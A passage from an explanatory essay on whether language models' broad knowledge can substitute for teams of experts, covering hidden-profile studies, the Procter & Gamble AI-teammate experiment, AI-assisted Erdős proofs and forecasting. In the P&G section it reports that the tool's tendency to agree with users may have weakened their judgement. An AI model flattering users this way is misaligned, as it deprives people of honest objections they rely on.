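In one of Jones's examples, the microprocessor, Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the account Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi documented the same shift towards teams in research papers across many fields, and linked it to the growing amount that researchers need to know.

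A language model avoids much of this burden. Its developer trains it once and can then copy the weights, so no copy has to learn the material again. But Jones is writing about the frontier of a field, where people invent things, and answering exam questions in 285 subfields does not put a model at the frontier of any of them. Another explanation for why research seems to be getting harder is that people have already found the easier ideas. If that is the main cause, even someone who had learned everything would struggle, and breadth would help less than it would if the burden of knowledge were the main cause.

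### The cost of putting knowledge back together

Specialists have to coordinate, and this limits how finely they can divide the work. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy made this argument in 1992. Suppose *n* specialists produce work worth B(*n*) and coordinating them costs C(*n*). It pays to add another specialist only while

B(*n* + 1) − B(*n*) > C(*n* + 1) − C(*n*).

As knowledge in a field deepens, each extra specialist adds more, so teams should grow, as they did in the patents Jones studied. They should also grow if coordination becomes easier. In either case, a team eventually reaches a size where another expert would know something useful, but not enough to justify the extra time spent coordinating.

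Part of the difficulty of coordinating a team comes from the number of links between people. A team of *n* has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the administrator's four specialists form 6 pairs, 12 specialists form 66, and 30 form 435. Few teams try to keep every pair informed. Twelve specialists can each report to one coordinator, which takes only 12 links, but the coordinator then needs enough breadth to recognise that the toxicologist's remark about oximeters matters to the press officer.

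One model can cover all 12 subjects without scheduling meetings or telling 12 people about the project. It still has to notice the connections between subjects, and there are 66 pairs of subjects to check, just as there were 66 pairs of experts, but it can check a pair in seconds.

### How groups lose what their members know

Suppose the toxicologist, the fire engineer and the lawyer meet to decide whether to reopen the smoke-damaged ward. All three know that the air looks clear and that the hospital needs the beds. Only the toxicologist knows that nobody has tested the soot in the ventilation ducts. Only the engineer knows that the sprinkler valve is still shut, and only the lawyer knows that the insurer hasn't inspected the ward yet.

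Each of them arrives with the same two reasons to reopen the ward and a different reason not to, so if every fact counts equally, each favours reopening. Together, they have two reasons to reopen it and three to keep it closed. If they begin by asking who is in favour of reopening, they will find that everyone agrees, and they may go home without mentioning any of the three reasons against. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because only someone who has all the facts can see the best choice.

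In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every student read everything. In the others, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with a different pair for each student, so the group together still had all eight. The instructions warned students that other members might have different information.

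Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 other groups. In the groups whose information favoured B, discussion made things worse, raising the share of students who preferred B from 61% to 75%.

Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact has a probability *p* of mentioning it, a fact known to *m* people comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

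If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time, and a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to recall and argue for facts that support the candidate they already prefer. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) also mentions the time and effort it takes to share everything.

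People can still choose wrongly after seeing all the relevant facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about a hiring decision, then a written discussion that contained all the information. Those whose partial information had pointed to the wrong choice hardly ever found the right one. Lack of motivation and conflicting goals are not the main problem either. In the experiment described in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, group members had the same goals and earned money for good choices, yet most groups still picked the inferior option.

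Later studies have mostly confirmed the pattern. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them. According to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when everyone had all of them.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. Groups that discussed more of the facts known to only one member performed better, with a correlation of 0.50. But members shared more when they resembled one another and when more of them could have reached the right answer alone. Specialists from different fields may well share the least, even though they have the most to gain from sharing. Groups also shared more when their discussions were structured, for example to make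 sure every member contributed.

The eightfold difference in these experiments probably exaggerates how much knowledge a real team of experts would lose. Researchers design hidden profiles so that everyone's first impression is wrong, which can't be true of most decisions. The students also had no reason to think any of them was an expert, whereas everyone in the hospital knows who the toxicologist is and can ask her.

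The study by Stasser and Titus offers a rough comparison between one broad mind and several narrow ones. Before any discussion, 67% of the students who had all the facts preferred A, the right choice. Only 18% of four-person groups chose A when their members had all the facts collectively but not individually. But when every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose A, which suggests that several well-informed people have an advantage over one. A model is also in a worse position than the fully informed student, who had every relevant fact on one short sheet.

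### Hidden profiles among models

Developers often run several copies of a model on one job, each with its own instructions and documents. The copies have the same weights, so all of them know toxicology. But if the valve records are only in one copy's input and the insurance policy is only in another's, the group has a hidden profile, as the students did.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the students' task to test this. Each copy receives some facts that all the copies share and some that only it has, and no copy can find the right answer from its own facts. The copies discuss the problem and decide. The researchers compare the group's accuracy with that of a single copy given all the facts from the start. If the single copy succeeds and the group fails, the fault must be in how the copies communicate, since each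 could have solved the problem if it had all the facts.

Groups of models fail in many of the same ways as groups of people, according to *Consilience* (2026), which reviews this work. It covers HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, some of which come from the studies of people. *Consilience* also warns that copies in discussion may do no better than one well-prompted copy, may settle too early on a persuasive wrong answer, and may amplify their shared errors. Methods for getting models to deliberate work well when the copies have most of their information in common and so have the least need for deliberation.

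However, if the valve records, the policy and the press statement all fit into one copy's input, the developer can put them there, and the hidden profile disappears. A human team can't do the same, because the toxicologist can't pass twenty years of training to the lawyer before the meeting. The problem remains for jobs with too many documents for one copy, or with documents that different parties must keep separate. So a broad model probably has its clearest advantage over a team when it works alone on a problem whose documents fit into its input. Dividing the same work among copies brings back some of the coordination problems.

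### The experiment at Procter & Gamble

The best evidence on real work comes from Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could replace some of what a colleague from another department contributes. The working paper covered 776 employees, but the figures here come from the later journal version, which covers 791.

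The employees worked in research and development or on the commercial side. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work alone or paired with someone from the other group, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. In a one-day online workshop between May and July 2024, the employees developed ideas for new products, packaging or marketing that their business units needed. Expert judges who didn't know who had used AI scored every solution from 1 to 10.

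The table's quality column shows how many standard deviations each group's average was above the average for people working alone without AI. The lengths and the shares in the top tenth are calculated from the published differences.

| Who worked on it | Solutions | Quality | In the top tenth | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 381 words |
| Pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | 412 words |
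| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | 886 words |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | 925 words |

A person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. The person with AI scored slightly higher, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude that they did better. Once people had AI, adding a human partner barely raised average quality. It roughly doubled the chance of a solution in the top tenth, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

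The results by department support the idea that breadth was part of what helped. Without AI, R&D staff working alone proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ones, but with AI this difference disappeared. People who rarely worked on new products also gained 0.32 standard deviations from the tool when working alone, which brought them to about the level of pairs that included someone who regularly did such work.

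Pairs without AI didn't integrate their knowledge especially well either. Their solutions tended to be technical or commercial, with fewer in between, and *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the more influential partner's view often won. Like the students, though to a lesser degree, the pairs had both kinds of knowledge but used mostly one. Solutions from pairs with AI were spread more evenly across that range.

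People working without AI were better at judging their own ideas. Each person or pair wrote five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people and pairs with AI. Choosing at random would have found the best idea 20% of the time. The AI users still ended up with better ideas, because all five of their options were better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the tool's tendency to agree with its users may have weakened their judgement, whereas a human colleague would have raised objections.

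This doesn't show that a model can replace a team of experts. The teams had two people, not 12, and they spent a day on early ideas that nobody had to build. The AI solutions were also more than twice as long, which may have impressed the judges. Since GPT-4 writes fluently about almost any subject, some of the gain could have come from better writing and more detail rather than from knowledge of the other department's field. But GPT-4 was already an old model when the results appeared, and newer ones might help more.

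An earlier laboratory experiment supports the same view. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) divided 435 professionals and students into 122 teams of three to five people. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT account, and some had an account for each member. The main conclusion was that generative AI improved team performance and reduced the need for traditional teams.

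### Which mixtures of knowledge pay off

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined which journals 17.9 million research papers cited together. Papers that mostly cited very conventional pairs of journals, but also included a few pairs that were much rarer than chance would predict, were about twice as likely as others to become highly cited. Teams were 37.7% more likely than authors working alone to add unusual combinations to familiar material.

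In a study of tens of millions of papers and patents, Shi and Evans (2023) also found that surprising combinations tended to have a large impact. These combinations came most often from researchers in one field who published a solution for readers in a distant one, and less often from individuals or teams who had mixed the fields themselves. Such outsiders know one subject deeply and have found a new place to apply it.

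Both studies measure impact by citations, and neither can show that unusual combinations cause success. But they suggest that how someone combines fields matters, as well as how many they know. A model has read the literature of both the outsider's field and the host field, so it can search for unusual combinations on a scale no researcher could attempt. If it tends to blend everything it knows evenly, as the P&G solutions perhaps did, it may miss the valuable combinations. A human specialist may also be better at telling which unusual combinations are promising.

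### What a team still offers

The strongest reason to keep several people involved is that they make different mistakes. If three experts each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and their errors are independent, the majority will be right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

of the time. Asking one model three times can remove slips that vary from one reply to the next, but it can't remove a false belief that is in the weights.

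This advantage is smaller for a team of specialists than it first appears. The calculation requires three people who can all answer the question, and a team with one toxicologist has only one opinion on cyanide. To catch her mistakes, the team needs a second toxicologist, or a doctor who knows enough to be suspicious. If the team divided its labour so efficiently that no two people knew the same things, nobody could check anyone else's work. A broad model could provide a useful second opinion in all 12 fields, since its errors should differ at least somewhat from the specialists'.

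Human colleagues are also more willing to disagree, if *The Cybernetic Teammate* is right that the tool's agreeableness hurt its users' judgement. But disagreement by itself doesn't bring out hidden knowledge. Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if some members preferred B and others C, because they would have to argue through more of the facts. These groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the groups that leaned towards B, though the difference was not statistically significant. The seven groups that found the right answer despite having split information all began with at least two members who favoured it. A lone toxicologist with the decisive fact therefore has a hard time even in a group that argues. A chairman who asks each specialist what the others have missed may help more than disagreement does.

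People also keep learning on the job. The engineer who investigates this fire will remember it, along with her own mistakes, when she inspects the next building. A released model won't remember the fire, although its users can save notes and give them to it the next time. Notes help with facts, but they are probably a poor substitute for twenty years of practice.

Human experts can also be held responsible for their advice. If the engineer certifies the ward as safe and it isn't, she can lose her licence and the hospital can sue her, so she has a reason to inspect the valve before signing. A model has no licence to lose, and the administrator who relies on it takes on the responsibility herself. This is partly a matter of law and could change, for example if the companies that sell models accepted liability for the models' advice.

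Adding a model to an existing team can create new problems. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which team performance fell when an AI took over a task, even though the AI did that task better than people. Trust and coordination also declined. Becker and Murphy's condition applies to AI teammates as much as to human ones.

For most questions on the morning after the fire, the administrator would have no one to ask if she didn't use the model, because she can't assemble 12 experts before noon and wouldn't pay for them if she could. The model can therefore be useful to her even if it is worse than each expert in their own field. She should still call a specialist for the few decisions that could injure a patient or lose a lawsuit. She can use the model to help work out which specialist to call, and to brief the toxicologist on what the press officer is about to announce.

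## Has broad knowledge led language models to discoveries?

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up. He got the idea from reading two groups of medical papers. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and the other that people with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood and sticky platelets. The two groups hardly cited each other, and nobody seemed to have suggested in print that fish oil might help. In 1989, a small controlled trial found that it delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease, but not in other patients.

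Swanson called this *undiscovered public knowledge*. Both halves of the link had been published, but the people who knew one half had no reason to read the other. A language model has trained on both literatures and on most others, so it ought to be very good at finding such links.

The simplest kind of undiscovered public knowledge is a published answer that the person who needs it hasn't seen, and models were finding these by 2025. GPT-5 found existing papers with solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that October as GPT-5's own solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The problems were listed as "open" on a website that collects Erdős's problems, but Thomas Bloom, who runs it, explained that this only means he doesn't know of a solution.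 The papers were still useful to Bloom, and such papers can be hard to find when different authors use different terms for the same thing.

Links like Swanson's are harder to find because there are so many pairs of findings to check. The 285 subfields in *SuperGPQA* form 40,470 pairs, and each pair of subfields contains many pairs of findings. If each subfield has 1,000 findings worth considering, there are 285,000 findings and about 40.6 billion pairs of them. If a model could examine a pair for one cent, examining all of them would cost about $406 million. If one pair in ten million held something valuable, the search would produce about 4,000 discoveries for only about $100,000 each.

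The discoveries are hard to recognise. If the model wrongly approved one in every hundred worthless pairs, the 4,000 discoveries would be mixed in with 406 million false leads. Broad knowledge supplies the candidates, but its value depends on choosing well among them and checking the choices without much effort.

### Patel's question

In 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly everything people know had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that a cure might follow. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* reprints the question with the blogger's 2023 answer: "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." By the time of the post, he was less sure.

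The essayist Gwern suggests in *LLM Daydreaming* that models lack two things, learning on the job and idle thought. With fixed weights, a model can't build on its own ideas over months as a researcher does. Gwern knows of no person with severe amnesia who has produced major new ideas. People also get ideas about one subject while doing something unrelated, whereas a model computes only in response to a prompt.

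Gwern's remedy is a *day-dreaming loop*. A program draws two concepts at random from a store, and a model looks for a non-obvious link between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and the program adds the good ideas to the store. Drawing two concepts at a time is probably enough, since a later draw can combine a stored idea with a third concept.

Nearly every pair of concepts the loop draws would yield nothing useful. Gwern guesses that the loop could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use, and few customers would pay that much for an occasional insight. Drawing only related concepts would save money, but it might exclude the pairs of distantly related concepts that matter most.

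In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blamed the models' training for how few discoveries they had made. He compared them to excellent students, who can fill in the gaps between things people already know but don't question what they were taught. He argued that they lack the skill of asking questions that nobody has thought or dared to ask, which exams don't reward.

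Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, gave a more mechanical explanation in an interview with Patel (*Grant Sanderson*). As a model predicts each next word, everything in the prompt steers it towards the field the prompt is about. If solving the problem requires a jump to a distant field, that jump is, almost by definition, an unlikely continuation. The chess network that outplayed its sources did so by nearly always choosing the most likely move, and a language model that chose its words the same way would rarely make such a jump.

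If Sanderson is right, repetition should help. Suppose a model makes the right jump with a probability of one in a thousand. A single run will almost certainly miss it, but at least one of 1,000 independent runs will make it with probability

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Training could also raise the probability itself. Patel replied that what a model's training rewards matters more than how the model produces text, and that developers could reward models for solving problems designed to need two fields at once. Laboratory tests in which models combine facts also suggest that they get better at the combinations they have practised.

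### Erdős problem 1196

Two mathematical results from the spring of 2026 bear on Patel's question. The first concerns *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The primes are one example, and {4, 6, 9} is another. Erdős added up 1/(*a* log *a*) over the members *a* of such a set and showed in 1935 that the total never exceeds a certain bound. With András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, he later conjectured that if every member is at least *x*, the total is at most 1 plus an amount that approaches zero as *x* grows. Bloom's website lists this conjecture as problem 1196.

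An autonomous run of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro generated the first proof of the conjecture, according to *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). Jared Lichtman, who co-wrote the paper with Terence Tao and others, had proved the best result before 2026, which had about 1.399 in place of 1.

The method uses a random walk down through the divisors of a number. The *von Mangoldt function*, Λ, gives each power of a prime the logarithm of that prime, and gives every other number zero. For 12, the relevant divisors are 2, 3 and 4, which get log 2, log 3 and log 2. These add up to log 12, and the same thing happens for every whole number:

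Σ Λ(*q*) over all divisors *q* of *n* = log *n*.

Dividing each term by log *n* therefore gives probabilities that add up to 1. The walk moves from *n* to *n*/*q* with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n*. For example, it moves from 12 to 4 about 44% of the time, and to 6 and 3 about 28% of the time each. It continues until it reaches 1. The walk is a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current position.

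Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so a walk can pass through a primitive set at most once. Each number *n* carries a flow of 1/(*n* log *n*), which the walk passes down to smaller numbers. The flow into each number almost equals the flow out of it. The total flow from numbers that are at least *x* to numbers below *x* is 1, with an error of at most a constant divided by log *x*. Because all the flow through the set must pass below *x*, and no walk goes through the set twice, the sum over the set can't exceed this total, apart from another small error. This is the bound Erdős and his colleagues conjectured.

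Much of the earlier work had in effect used a non-random walk that always divides by the largest prime factor. For example, it goes from 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. A result in Lichtman's earlier work helps explain, in hindsight, why abandoning that rule was worthwhile. But nobody seems to have tried the von Mangoldt version in the 90 years since Erdős's paper.

Breadth of knowledge probably contributed little here. The von Mangoldt function is standard in textbooks on prime numbers, and Markov chains are standard in probability, so specialists in primitive sets would have known about both, but they hadn't combined them. In terms of the earlier formula, the specialists had stored both facts and could easily recall them, but didn't notice that they were relevant. The discovery came mostly from the model's reasoning, and perhaps partly from the number of attempts, since people had been running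 models on Erdős's problems for months.

A similar run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved a second conjecture from the same group of problems, but people did much of the other work that followed. Their main contributions to a new, shorter proof of a conjecture that Lichtman had already settled were the downward chain and two of the lemmas. The mathematicians also wrote and checked the final proofs, and others soon extended the method to polynomials and permutations.

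### The unit distance problem

The second result depends much more on breadth. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found arrangements with about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant, and believed that no arrangement could have many more. That exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, while the best upper bound, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3.

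In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The proof did not give a value for δ, but a simplified version by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and raised δ to just over 0.014. With this value, the number of unit-distance pairs per point can keep rising by about 3% for every tenfold increase in *n*. The conjecture implied that this growth rate would have to shrink towards zero.

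Erdős started with a square grid. A grid point has 8 others at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2². It has 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1105, since 65 = 5 × 13 and 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17. Multiplying by another new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of points at that distance. Shrinking the grid then turns the chosen distance into 1. But longer distances need a larger grid, so the gain is slow.

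The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model's proof replaces these with the whole numbers of larger *number fields*, which are number systems built by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. In a field of degree 2*f*, the whole numbers form a regular lattice in 2*f* dimensions, and the proof projects part of this lattice onto the plane to get the set of points.

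In a suitable field, a single ordinary prime such as 101 breaks into 2*f* prime factors. The number of ways to combine these factors grows with *f*, and each useful combination produces differences of length exactly 1. Two other quantities offset this gain. The *discriminant* measures how thinly the lattice is spread, and the *class number* measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In most sequences of fields, these quantities grow too fast as the degree rises.

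The exceptions are *class field towers*, infinite sequences of ever larger fields whose existence Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s. In a tower, the costs grow only by a fixed factor for each step in *f*. The construction therefore gives at most *A*^*f* points and at least *B*^*f* pairs, where *B* is greater than *A*, so the exponent is at least

log *B* / log *A* > 1

however large *f* becomes.

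None of the main ingredients was new. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument to study class groups. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which chosen primes split as the proof requires, and other mathematicians had used towers to design codes and pack spheres. This resembles Swanson's case, because two groups of people each knew half of what the solution needed. Noga Alon believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But Timothy Gowers, who had thought about it a little, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the solution in detail. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood have that background but had never heard of the problem.

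Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, knew both halves and had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields, without success. He thought of using fields of increasing degree, but found them "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Sawin explains that fixing any single field and taking more and more points gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggested that changing the field would help. Most people also believed the conjecture, so they spent their time trying to prove it.

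The model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample. Shankar, who read the record, says the model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Bloom credits both "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. The model's broad knowledge gave it the techniques, but it also had to reason through a long series of choices about the sizes of the primes and the fields to complete the construction.

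Wood believes that if the mathematicians who studied the proof had spent the same amount of time together looking for a counterexample, they would have found one. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. On her account, the model did what such a team could have done, without anyone having to guess in advance which experts to call.

Patel told Sanderson that the result was the kind of connection he had asked Amodei about. He admitted that he was changing his standard by next asking for models that pose interesting problems or invent new concepts.

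### Hints and attempts

Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try number fields of increasing degree. He guesses that this series is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for the 2010s solution to Erdős's related problem about distinct distances.

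His measure also shows how far trial and error can replace insight. A searcher who lacks the *k* bits of hints they need can try all 2^*k* possibilities instead. That takes 1,024 attempts for 10 bits, which is feasible, and about a billion for 30 bits. A model with broad knowledge needs fewer hints about which tools exist, and a company with a lot of computing power can guess more of the remaining hints.

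It is hard to judge how much the models were guessing unless we know about their failures. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often models have claimed proofs that were wrong. Daniel Litt adds that the best autonomous work has come from running models on entire lists of problems, some of which they solve, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

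In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 conversation with Patel, Tao said that AI had helped solve about 50 of some 1,100 Erdős problems, but that almost all of those 50 had basically no prior literature. A typical solution combined an obscure technique with another published result. When people ran models systematically through the problems, the success rate on any given one was perhaps 1% or 2%. The models looked much better than that because only the successes spread on social media. Three recent attempts to run leading models on every problem had produced no further solutions by AI alone.

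He compared the models to machines that can jump two metres high in a dark mountain range full of cliffs. They can clear any cliff below that height, including ones people have missed, but they can't climb partway up, hold on and try again from there. A model that fails leaves little partial progress. He concluded that models "excel at breadth" and human experts at depth, and that science should be reorganised to use both.

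Patel was more hopeful, arguing that once models reach a given level, their owners can apply them to every problem at that level, which nobody can do with a human mathematician. This works even when the success rate is low. At 1% or 2%, models that tried 1,100 problems would still solve 11 to 22 of them.

Some of Tao's description was out of date within two months. The unit distance problem had a long literature, and many people had worked on it. Problem 1196 also had earlier partial results, and the method used on it led to several further theorems. This progress was cumulative, though it accumulated mostly in people, their papers and discussions on Bloom's website rather than in the model's weights.

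### Ten results, then 722 manuscripts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. They cover fields as far apart as group theory, quantum complexity and lattice cryptography, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the computing needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 in total. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took this to be the cost of each solution, and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had paid to attempt without finding a solution.

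The results also depended more on recent work than OpenAI first claimed. In its announcement, OpenAI described the problems as having seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reported experts' objections that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A person who fails to cite a paper may not have known about it, but a model has probably trained on it. This makes it hard to tell whether the model recalled the idea or worked it out afresh, which is a recurring problem in judging models with broad knowledge.

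On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. If each family settles one problem, the success rate is about 9%, compared with Tao's figure of 1% or 2%.

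The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the problems were different and some of the results are only partial progress. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reports that some mathematicians suspect the model may have posed some of the problems itself, because the problems seemed too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. If it did, it may have chosen problems it could solve. Confirmation would also be interesting because Wolf said models couldn't pose good problems. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about whether the model had posed any of the problems.

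An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If the failures took as long, each family of results required about 4,000 × 3 / 372 ≈ 32 hours, which is very little for an open research problem. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, which would mean the company wasn't just picking the best of many tries. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, says people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

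Some of the manuscripts are incorrect. About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs may contain serious errors. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Other mathematicians disagree about the quality of the papers they have read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era.

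If most of the results hold up, a single model has done original work in number theory, operator algebras, statistical physics and theoretical computer science, which is more fields than any living mathematician works in. That would extend superhuman breadth from answering questions to research. The results wouldn't show that the model connects those fields, because a paper on operator algebras might use only that field's standard tools. Mathematicians would have to read the proofs to find out how many use a method from a distant field, as the unit distance proof did.

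Tao's claim about depth has also weakened. In September, OpenAI said the same model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize, in a run of about 88 hours. That is much longer sustained reasoning on one problem than Tao described in March. But Infobae calls the solution controversial. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If they are right, the model started with part of the work already done.

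Disputes like this could reduce the public knowledge that broad models depend on. Tao warned, in a remark quoted by Willison, that even a rumour about someone's project can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve the problem first. Researchers might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

### Experimental science

Generating many candidate ideas works unusually well in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof, whereas in experimental science somebody usually has to run a trial. Tao told Patel that AI has reduced the effort of generating ideas to almost zero, which leaves verification as the bottleneck. Swanson had faced this problem long before, when he and Neil Smalheiser wrote Arrowsmith, a program that listed possible links between two medical literatures for a person to sort through.

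One of the better tests in biology used a question that researchers had answered but whose answer they had not yet published. In February 2025, Google described its *AI co-scientist*, in which several copies of its Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how a certain family of DNA elements gets into many species of bacteria. The system's top-ranked answer was that the elements use the tails of different viruses, as the group had found over several years of experiments.

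This was an impressive result, though the system had more to go on than it first appeared. The group had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements take tails from viruses, and the system had access to it. Penadés has said that the pieces were all in print, but in different places. The system still had to combine them, much as Swanson did with fish oil. It also generated and ranked several hypotheses, so repeated attempts probably helped. It had taken the group years of laboratory work to show that the top-ranked hypothesis was right.

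Anthropic's more recent claim that Claude contributed to a discovery in biochemistry is harder to judge. Reuters reported it on 23 September 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much of the work was Claude's. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

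If so, Claude may have got the decisive information from those findings rather than from its broad knowledge. It could still have contributed by connecting the findings to other biochemistry that the group didn't know, or by reasoning about them more carefully. The published result would look the same in each case. To help separate these explanations, researchers could run the same model on the same question without the Copenhagen findings and count how many runs it takes to reach the answer.

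## Does broad knowledge make for better forecasts and strategic judgement?

Good forecasters often start with a *base rate*, the share of similar cases in which the same thing happened. To predict whether the smoke-damaged ward will reopen within a month, the hospital administrator could find out how long other hospitals took after a fire. She could also ask how quickly insurers settle such claims, how long sprinkler parts take to arrive and how often inspectors insist on a second visit. Each question belongs to a different trade, and a holdup in any of them could delay the reopening. Someone who knows only about building repairs will probably overlook some of these delays and be too optimistic.

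*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a forecast that drew on several fields. A new philanthropic project aims to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and the blog's author asked a system made by the start-up FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to fall by half by 2040. Five minutes later, the system answered 7%. Its reasons came from virology (more than 200 viruses cause colds), drug development (trials and approval would use up much of the time), people's habits (few will keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness) and public health statistics (the United States doesn't routinely count colds). If success takes four steps, each with an even chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%, so a virologist who considered only the viruses would have given a higher number.

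Nobody will know before 2040 whether colds have halved, and the system looked up at least some of its evidence. Forecasts with known outcomes are better evidence of whether broad knowledge helps.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he divided them into *hedgehogs*, who explain most events with one big idea, and *foxes*, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more easily. He took the names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The foxes' forecasts were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialty, perhaps because they knew so many facts they could use to defend their big idea.

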